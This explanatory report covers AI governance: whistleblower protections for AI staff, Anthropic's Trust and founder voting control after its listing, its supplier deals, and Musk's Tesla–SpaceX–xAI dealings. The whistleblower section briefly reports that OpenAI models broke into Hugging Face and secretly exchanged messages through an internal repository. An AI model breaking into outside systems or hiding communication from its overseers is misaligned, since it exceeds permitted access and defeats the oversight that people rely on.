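Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised the problem of lawful risks in June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories objected that sweeping confidentiality terms kept staff from speaking about the risks they saw, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not cover dangers that governments had yet to regulate. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

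- not to use or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, or to take vested equity in retaliation
- to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

A company would probably find the promise about confidential information hardest to accept, since the employee would judge when the other channels had failed, and competitors could read what she published. The letter had no legal force. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

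### California, the European Union and Congress

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has protected some staff since January 2026. The European Union opened a reporting channel in November 2025 and extended its general whistleblower protections to reports about AI in August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, is still a bill.

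| | California's SB 53 | European Union | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law on AI, security lapses, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
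| Anonymous channel | Inside every developer with revenue above $500 million | At the European Commission's AI Office | None |
| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Remedies in national courts, where the employer must justify the dismissal | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 is the only American law among the three kinds of protection that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic can already use, but it is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill's standard of a "substantial and specific" danger, which courts have applied to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The difference would have mattered before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An employee who foresaw that break-in might have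 struggled to show that it threatened $1 billion in damage, though she could have reported a breach of the safety framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish and follow.

The law also protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act, so it does not cover an interview with a journalist. Its remedies are stronger than the table suggests, because once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

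SB 53's internal reporting channel may be its most useful part for a board. A large developer must update an anonymous reporter every month and summarise the reports for its directors and officers every quarter. Officers accused of wrongdoing do not receive the summaries about themselves. In 2023 OpenAI's independent directors learned of executives' complaints about Altman through screenshots and a disappearing email. A channel like this could have brought them safety complaints regularly, though it might not have covered complaints about Altman's honesty or investments.

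The European protections cover more people. In some cases they also cover public disclosure, such as when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. They cancel contract terms that waive a whistleblower's rights. They apply only to reports of breaches of the law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a warning about a neglected risk can be a report of a breach. An employee in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but she would probably struggle to get her job back through a European court.

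The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and by June 2025 it had the support of 22 groups, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would give whistleblowers six years to bring a claim but, unlike the SEC's programme, would offer them no reward.

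Unless the protections get into the defence bill, sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump may still be an obstacle, as Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that he considered existing powers over technology companies adequate. Reuters also described a draft Senate measure that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Depending on its final wording, the measure could weaken SB 53.

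### Whether staff speak more freely

Twelve former OpenAI employees, including Markov, signed a court brief in April 2025. Signing it would have been very expensive for them under the old exit terms. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who helped train new models at Anthropic, resigned publicly and said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, he thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere but that no company could build such systems responsibly without government action or a coordinated slowdown.

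Financial Express reported that other former employees then described their own resignations and fears. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, called in *The Guardian* for governments to protect the public from out-of-control AI, as quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

Current staff have spoken out less often. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is a notable exception. He said publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two years earlier, the OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter did not feel able to give their names.

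The new laws probably contributed little to this change. SB 53 does not protect statements to the public, and Coxon may not have been a covered employee, since his job was preparing training data. Publicity and the companies' own concessions contributed more. The concessions left ordinary confidentiality duties in place, so staff can give their opinion of a company much more safely than they can publish its documents. Coxon and Hubinger offered general judgements about danger, but a regulator looking for self-dealing or a concealed accident needs specific evidence.

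In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the decision and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, but the case gives staff a reason for caution. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because her concerns fell far below its threshold for a catastrophe, though the federal bill might have.

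OpenAI has meanwhile begun to publish more about its own failures. In September 2026 it described six incidents of unexpected behaviour by its models and promised to report future ones sooner, even before it had fully fixed them. In one of the six, models had used an internal software repository to exchange messages. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May, but the public learned of it almost four months later, after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI still chooses which incidents to publish.

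From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures on reports that AI staff make under SB 53. Until then, there is no official public count of how many employees have used the law to report a danger while still employed.

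## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders' voting share

OpenAI put a charity in control of its company, but most of the charity's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2020, gave a similar power to a Long-Term Benefit Trust run by outsiders, who elect a majority of Anthropic's directors and may not directly own its shares. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it created a single share that gives seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Public investors therefore can't outvote the founders or the Trust. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion with options and similar rights included.

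### Five classes of share

Anthropic, like OpenAI's for-profit company, is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to the public.

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust elects four of them. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed on 26 October, describes the Trust's share class and four others.

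| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other three directors | No |
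| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The seven founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote in Founder LLC, which holds the Class F share, so any four of them decide how the LLC votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member, although Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people often call him a co-founder.

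According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A shareholders' vote if the founders can't reach a majority. If six remaining founders split three against three, the decision would therefore go to ordinary shareholders, who otherwise can't win a general vote against the founders.

The founders' majority of the general vote does not depend on how much of the company they own. After the share sale, each held about 3.2% of the Class A shares, a stake that carries 1.6% of all votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. With the Class F share, the seven founders have about 61% of the general vote. Each has promised to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that they can do so without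 losing the 50.1% that comes from the Class F share. They can also sometimes keep the votes attached to shares they give away. Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies over 4.6 million shares that now belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend how to spend the money.

The founders lose the Class F vote once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders keep the full 50.1%, even as others leave. If only three were left, any two would be a majority, and those two could be the Amodei siblings. Once the Class F share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Only about a third of them would then face election in any year, so a hostile buyer would need longer to replace them. The Trust's power has no end date, although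 others can amend it.

Anthropic justifies the arrangement by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasted the arrangement with SpaceX, which Elon Musk alone controls. Seven founders can restrain one another only if some are willing to dissent, and this group has stayed together since leaving OpenAI.

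### Three decisions

The Trust and the founders have different powers, and the effect of combining them depends on the decision.

| Decision | The Trust | The founders | Public investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | Its four directors can do it together | Can't block it with the Class F share | No vote |
| Sell the company | At least one of its four directors must agree | A majority must agree | Can't force or block a sale the founders have decided on |
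| Change or remove the Trust | Can consent | Can overrule the Trust if employees join them | Can't do it alone |

The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei as CEO themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Four of the seven directors would have to vote for it, but the trustees appoint four directors and can replace them until all four agree. Amodei could still remain a director, because the founders' votes decide who fills the other three seats.

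A dismissal of Amodei might not last. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but they agreed to reinstate him within days because staff threatened to leave. At Anthropic, the other founders run computing, science and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI models). If they threatened to leave with Amodei, the Trust would face similar pressure from people who also hold most of the shareholder votes.

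Both the board and the shareholders must approve a sale of the company. Four directors must approve it, so the three elected by the founders would need the support of at least one Trust appointee. The founders decide the shareholder vote with their 50.1%. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any directors while the founders stayed united. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the structure could hinder an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors.

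Before the listing, Anthropic also had to warn the Trust of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. A warning is useful only if it arrives before the board votes, because the trustees can then replace a director who intends to approve a deal they oppose.

### How many votes it takes to remove the Trust

Published accounts differ on what it takes to change the Trust's powers because each describes different rules, in force at a different time. According to one, 75% of the votes is enough. According to another, no vote is enough without the Trust's consent, and according to a third, the founders and employees can make the change together.

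When Anthropic created the Trust, it let large majorities of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent, because nobody had tried such a design before. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an entry on the reference site Longterm Wiki, gives the threshold as 75% of the voting power until November 2025. The site uses AI to check its entries, and its check of this one found a second route to changing the Trust, which required majorities of the founders and of the investors who held preferred shares.

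In September 2026 Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation, which sets out the rights of each class of share. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, Loops (2026) found nothing in the amended certificate that let shareholders override the Trust. Shareholders could turn the Class T share into ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes. Loops inferred that any way around the trustees had to be in the Trust's own agreement, which was still secret.

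Anthropic released that agreement with its prospectus on 26 October. Two days later, after a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them. His analysis is the best guide to the current rules because it describes the structure Anthropic adopted for the listing.

Requiring employees' support means that the founders can't remove the Trust merely by winning over some large investment funds. If Anthropic had kept a simple 75% threshold and counted the Class F votes towards it, the founders would have started with 61% of the votes and needed only about a third of the rest.

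However, employees judging the Trust have a financial interest in its decisions. Their Class E shares carry no financial rights, but most staff also own ordinary shares or options, and a Trust that delayed a profitable model would cost them money. OpenAI's staff had a similar interest when they sided with Altman in 2023. Anthropic's staff might behave differently, since some have publicly criticised the company's approach to safety. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), and therefore their say over the Trust.

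### The trustees

The Trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic chose the first five. The Class T share carries no financial rights, and trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, which separates their wealth from the company's. The founders have far more at stake because each kept about 240 million shares, including some options, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. If a decision to delay a model reduced the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper.

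Banning trustees from owning shares does not remove conflicts of interest from their other work. Two of the first five trustees left for that reason. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he has helped oversee both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI.

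Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the Trust. Later appointments include Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge; and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. None of them is an AI researcher. Mowshowitz called the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise, but it has defended recent appointments on broader grounds. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Trustees also arguably need to be good judges of people, since they choose directors and have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

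That argument would be stronger if the directors they chose had the missing expertise. In October 2026 the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful knowledge of how a regulated industry tests dangerous products, but neither man has a background in AI safety research. OpenAI's equivalent committee is chaired by a machine learning professor and can halt a release. Anthropic has given outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, so they can contribute technical knowledge, but they have no votes.

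The Trust was also slow to use its main power. It appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Narasimhan joined in April 2026. Loops worked out by elimination that the Trust had also chosen Liddell, which means it had filled all four of its seats by then. But Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. Loops presumed that he left because of a conflict of interest.

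For at least four months, the Trust's appointees held only three of the six occupied seats on a board whose main safeguard was an independent majority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. The trustees could have restored their majority by appointing one more person, so they were responsible for the delay.

Apart from choosing directors, the trustees have done little that outsiders can observe. They wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress towards its mission. The Trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or opposed a decision by management. The trustees may have changed decisions privately, through advice or the directors they appointed. Even one published example of this would help to show that the Trust can restrain the company,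 as Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models did for OpenAI's safety committee.

### The insiders' own dealings

The prospectus gave outsiders their first detailed account of what Anthropic's leaders own. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the public offering, worth about $280 million at the offer price. Together they raised nearly $2 billion. They and other large holders must wait up to a year before selling most of their remaining shares.

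Daniela Amodei's reported holding includes options and stock units belonging to her husband, Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder, who now works at Anthropic. The company must report his pay as a related-party transaction if it exceeds $120,000 a year. Although she is a founder and the board supervises her brother, she also sits on the board's nominating committee. She can serve on it because Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's rule that independent directors nominate board members. Anthropic counts as a controlled company because the Trust's independent trustees can elect a majority of the board. The damage is limited, since the Trust elects four directors whatever the committee recommends.

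Some directors were also possible buyers in the offering. Hastings holds only 9,410 shares, as stock units, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. But a donor-advised fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares, and Liddell was considering buying about $3 million. Neither the fund nor Liddell was bound to buy.

Access to shares at the offer price was valuable. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At that price, Hastings's fund would have had a paper gain of about $51 million on a full purchase, and Liddell would have gained about $500,000. The fund's gain would have gone to charity. Even so, a board that approves a share sale can judge the price better if none of its members hopes to buy.

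Directors can also have a conflict of interest if their companies are Anthropic's customers. By September 2026, more than 30% of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies had each provided Anthropic with at least $100,000 of revenue over 12 months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. An executive of a large company who joins Anthropic's board therefore has a good chance of also working for one of its customers.

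If Novartis paid Anthropic a few million dollars a year, the SEC's exemption for people who are only directors or small shareholders of the other company would not cover Narasimhan, because he runs Novartis. Anthropic would have to decide whether his interest in the contract was material, and report it if so. The sum would be small for both companies, but Novartis would want cheap and uninterrupted access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and its chief executive would sit on the committee that considers whether Claude is safe.

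### Amazon, Google and Broadcom

Anthropic's outside investors once included the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose bankruptcy estate later sold its stake. The largest are now companies that sell Anthropic computing power, including Amazon and Google, which each owned more than $100 billion of its shares at the offer price. Both also sell Claude to their own cloud customers for a fee and compete with Anthropic by building their own AI models.

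Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or about $2.16 billion, went through the two companies' cloud services, according to Anthropic's filing. Reuters calculated from the same filing that Anthropic paid them roughly $351 million in fees, or 16 cents for each dollar of those sales. The arrangement also gives two of Anthropic's competitors information about its prices.

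| Company | What it provides | Known terms of its investment |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Computing power, and sales through its cloud service | Stake worth over $100 billion, with a cap of 12%; some funding depends on computing capacity |
| Google | Computing power, and sales through its cloud service | Stake worth over $100 billion; $30 billion of funding can depend on Anthropic's revenue |
| Broadcom | Chips, which an Anthropic subsidiary leases | Up to $42 billion of loans that cover the rent on the chips |

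Alphabet (Google's parent company), AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of shares privately at the time of the listing. All of them make or sell chips or computing power.

The Broadcom loan lets Anthropic defer rent but gives it no cash. Each quarter the subsidiary owes rent for the chips, and Broadcom can accept a note, a promise to pay later, instead of money. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it as it falls due. After five years, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.9 billion at 13%. Broadcom therefore earns rent and interest from a company in which it also owns shares.

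These investors have an incentive to help Anthropic succeed, but owning part of a customer only slightly reduces the incentive to overcharge it. If Amazon owns about a tenth of Anthropic and charges it an extra dollar, Amazon gains a dollar as a supplier and loses roughly ten cents as a shareholder. Competition between suppliers protects Anthropic better, since Anthropic can move some of its work from one to another.

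Anthropic presents the relationships as an advantage because its partners' sales networks reach customers faster than it could alone. In the prospectus, it also conceded that its reliance on a few partners creates "complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest". Its commitments to buy computing power and other infrastructure have grown from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to about $895 billion. About $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can pay that amount, but it would be in great difficulty if it stopped growing.

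Anthropic has limited its suppliers' formal power. Business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which carry no general votes, and no supplier has a seat on the board. Critics had worried that Amazon and Google could buy enough shares to help vote the Trust away, but non-voting shares largely remove that danger.

The financing terms may influence Anthropic more than votes would. If $30 billion from Google depends on revenue, holding back a model for safety reasons could cost Anthropic some of that funding as well as the sales. Even if Google took no part in the decision, the directors the Trust appointed would have to weigh the lost money, and the law requires them to consider shareholders' interests alongside the mission. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security.

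### What the listing made public

Anthropic described the Trust in general terms from 2023 but did not publish its agreement, so outsiders could not check how the trustees might lose their power. On 7 October 2026, Loops argued that a company with a mission to benefit humanity owed the public an account of who controlled it, and called for the release of the Trust's agreement and a separate voting agreement. The 33 exhibits Anthropic filed later that month included the Trust's agreement, the founders' agreement, a stockholders' agreement and the contracts with Amazon, Google and Broadcom.

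The timing suggests that the stock exchange listing led to disclosure where criticism had not. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* cited unnamed sources in reporting that the company was asking shareholders to approve the founders' special share. A month later, anyone could read the terms. As a listed company, Anthropic will also have to report its insiders' dealings every year.

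The SEC's disclosure rule on related parties may not cover all of Anthropic's suppliers. It applies to owners of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, so a partner that held only Class N shares could fall outside it, however large its stake. Anthropic would still have to disclose contracts important enough to matter to investors.

Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts it filed, including the price of the chips, the amount of computing capacity that Amazon's funding depends on, and the revenue targets in Google's agreement. SEC rules allow a company to withhold terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. Competitors could exploit the chip prices. The case for hiding the revenue targets is weaker, because $30 billion may depend on them, and without them outsiders can't estimate how much a cautious decision would cost the company.

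## Deals between Tesla, SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk is chief executive of both the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, the AI company behind the Grok chatbot. xAI had bought Musk's social network, X, a year earlier. These companies trade with one another, invest in one another and need the same engineers and chips. When two of them make a deal, a gain for one company's shareholders can be a loss for the other's.

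Musk owns about 20% of Tesla, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed on 3 June. Based on the share counts in the same document, he owns about 46% of SpaceX, including restricted shares that he keeps only if he meets certain conditions. If Tesla overpaid SpaceX by a dollar, Musk would lose 20 cents through Tesla and gain 46 cents through SpaceX, while Tesla's other shareholders would lose 80 cents. This explains why Tesla's shareholders want somebody else to set the price, though it doesn't show that he has ever arranged such a deal.

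Musk clearly controls SpaceX. After its June 2026 share sale, he held 82.4% of the votes, and only holders of its Class B shares, nearly all of which he owns, can remove him as chief executive. Whether he controls Tesla is disputed. In a case over his 2018 pay, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that he did, although he had only 21.9% of the shares, because his "superstar" status and his ties to the directors kept the board from bargaining freely. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay in December 2025, but only because it thought cancelling it was the wrong remedy. The justices had "varying views on liability", according to Mondaq's *Delaware Corporate Law At An Inflection Point*, and did not decide whether Musk controlled the company.

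### The deals, 2023 to 2026

Musk began running xAI in March 2023, while Tesla was developing its own AI for cars and robots. Tesla shareholders later sued him, alleging that he diverted microchips from Tesla to X and xAI and used Tesla's data to develop xAI's products. National Technology News' *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion* reported their claim that at least 11 Tesla employees had left for xAI. Musk said in June 2024 that Tesla had nowhere to install the chips and that they would have sat in a warehouse.

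The later deals involved shares and much larger sums.

| Date | Deal | Price | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | xAI buys X | $33 billion in xAI shares, with xAI valued at $80 billion, by Musk's account | Musk controlled both companies |
| July 2025 (reported) | SpaceX invests in xAI | $2 billion | Musk controlled both companies |
| January 2026 | Tesla agrees to invest in xAI | About $2 billion | Tesla, after a review under its related-party policy |
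| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | $250 billion in SpaceX shares, with SpaceX valued at $1 trillion | Musk controlled both companies |

The *Wall Street Journal* found little business reason for SpaceX's investment, according to Fortune (2025). SpaceX was using Grok only for some customer support at Starlink, its satellite internet service.

Tesla's investment in xAI is better documented. Tesla told shareholders that it had bought on "market terms consistent with those previously agreed to by other investors", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026). Paying the same price as outsiders is a reasonable safeguard, because they had no reason to overpay on Musk's behalf. This addresses the price, but not whether a carmaker should have invested $2 billion in xAI at all.

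Tesla signed an agreement to buy xAI shares on 16 January, but the deal still needed regulators' approval when SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February. Tesla's right to xAI shares became a right to SpaceX shares, and SpaceX issued it 3.8 million of them on 12 March, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla’s $2 Billion xAI Bet Just Got Folded Into SpaceX* (2026). Tesla's shareholders had thus paid for part of an AI company but received less than 1% of a rocket company. After a share split, Tesla's holding was worth about $2.56 billion at SpaceX's June offer price of $135, a paper gain of 28% in five months.

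### How the price of a merger moves value

When one company buys another with its own shares, the price determines how much of the combined company each group of shareholders will own. SpaceX gave 0.1433 of its shares for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders got a fifth of the combined company.

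Nobody knew exactly what xAI was worth, since neither company's shares traded on an exchange. If its true value was $150 billion, the combined company would be worth $1.15 trillion, and the fifth that went to xAI's shareholders would be worth $230 billion. They would have gained $80 billion from SpaceX's shareholders. If xAI was worth $350 billion, its shareholders would have lost $80 billion to SpaceX's.

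The table divides those sums between a controlling shareholder and everyone else. It assumes illustrative stakes for him of 40% in SpaceX and 50% in xAI, and that the merger itself created no value.

| True value of xAI | Other SpaceX shareholders | Other xAI shareholders | Controlling shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | Lose $48 billion | Gain $40 billion | Gains $8 billion |
| $250 billion | No change | No change | No change |
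| $350 billion | Gain $48 billion | Lose $40 billion | Loses $8 billion |

The controlling shareholder gains or loses little from the price because a gain on one of his stakes nearly offsets the loss on the other. If the stakes were equal, the price wouldn't affect him financially. That weakens the suspicion that he would rig it, but it also gives him little reason to bargain hard for either side. The other shareholders have $40 billion or more at stake, and those who don't own both companies need their own negotiator.

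A special committee of directors with no stake in the other company usually negotiates such deals. The committee typically asks an investment bank for a fairness opinion, a letter stating that the price is fair in financial terms. It is unclear whether outside shareholders had either safeguard when SpaceX bought xAI. SpaceX's accountants treated both that merger and xAI's purchase of X as deals between "entities under common control", and this common control creates the conflict of interest.

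### Tesla's vote on xAI

At Tesla's annual meeting in November 2025, shareholders held a non-binding vote on a proposal that the board authorise an investment in xAI. Musk had promised the vote that July, writing that if it were up to him, Tesla "would have invested in xAI long ago". Holders of about 1.06 billion shares voted for the proposal, holders of 916 million voted against, and holders of 473 million abstained.

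The shareholder proposal for Tesla to invest in xAI failed with 43% support because Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against. Without the abstentions, it would have passed with 54%. Tesla invested two months later, and Musk told analysts, "We're just doing what shareholders asked us to do, pretty much", according to Fortune (2026). The Deep Dive's *Tesla Doubles Down On xAI With $2B Investment* reported the investment under a headline that described the vote as a rejection.

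Both descriptions have some basis, which is a good reason to decide before a vote how it will be counted and what will follow from the result. This vote was only advisory, so the board was free to invest either way. Because Musk was on both sides of the deal, a separate count of the shares he didn't own would have been more useful than either percentage.

### What SpaceX's prospectus disclosed

SpaceX had to disclose its dealings with insiders since 2023 before it could list its shares on 12 June 2026, in a listing that raised $75 billion. Many of these dealings were small. For example, SpaceX paid $4 million in 2025 to a security company that Musk owns, and xAI paid $2 million in rent for a property owned by another of his companies.

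Tesla's sales to xAI were much larger. xAI bought $191 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2024, $506 million in 2025, and $303 million in the first four months of 2026, mostly for Megapacks, Tesla's large batteries. SpaceX's purchases from Tesla rose from $4 million in 2024 to $147 million in 2025. This revenue partly counters the complaint that value flows only away from Tesla.

SpaceX described its own agreements with Tesla as "no less favorable to SpaceX" than unrelated companies could get. This assures SpaceX's shareholders that the company did not pay too much, but it does not assure Tesla's shareholders that Tesla charged enough. SpaceX gave no such assurance when describing xAI's purchases from Tesla, which were more than three times as large as SpaceX's own in 2025.

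The biggest deals were with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm run by Antonio Gracias, who has sat on SpaceX's board since 2010. Valor leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three leases that commit the subsidiary to pay about $20.2 billion. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, and Valor had received $2.8 billion by the end of April 2026. The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links* (2026) noted that SpaceX accounted for some of the leases as "failed sale-leaseback" arrangements. In a sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment and rents it back. If the seller keeps control of the equipment, the sale "fails" and accountants treat the buyer's money as a loan. Valor was therefore, in effect, lending to a company whose parent has Gracias on its board.

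Funds linked to Valor also own about 4% of SpaceX, a stake too small to give Valor much reason to keep the rent low. SpaceX disclosed the totals but did not compare the rent with market rates. There is no evidence that the rent is too high, and few lenders could have financed so much equipment so quickly.

SpaceX promised to adopt a written policy on such deals when it listed. Its audit committee must now approve them, and a member with an interest in a deal can't take part. The policy came after the leases and the purchase of xAI. The committee began with two members. One of them, Steve Jurvetson, was a Tesla director until 2020. SpaceX's board counts him as independent, and he meets the stock exchange's test for independence.

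Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported that SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the SEC that SpaceX had not mentioned the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger. The complaint came four days after the listing, too late to inform anyone who had bought at the offer price.

### The shareholder suits

Three groups of Tesla shareholders filed derivative suits in Delaware in the spring of 2024. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue insiders on the company's behalf, and any damages normally go to the company. The first suit concerned Musk's sales of Tesla shares. The other two also objected to xAI. The plaintiffs in one of them, a Cleveland bakers' and teamsters' pension fund and two individuals, called it "preposterous" that a chief executive could start a competing company and divert staff and resources to it, according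 to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024).

The plaintiffs' main legal claim is that Musk took a corporate opportunity, a business prospect that belonged to Tesla. Musk and the board replied that the plaintiffs had not shown that Tesla had "any legitimate interest" in developing an AI chatbot, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors*. They called the remaining claims an attempt to second-guess routine business decisions.

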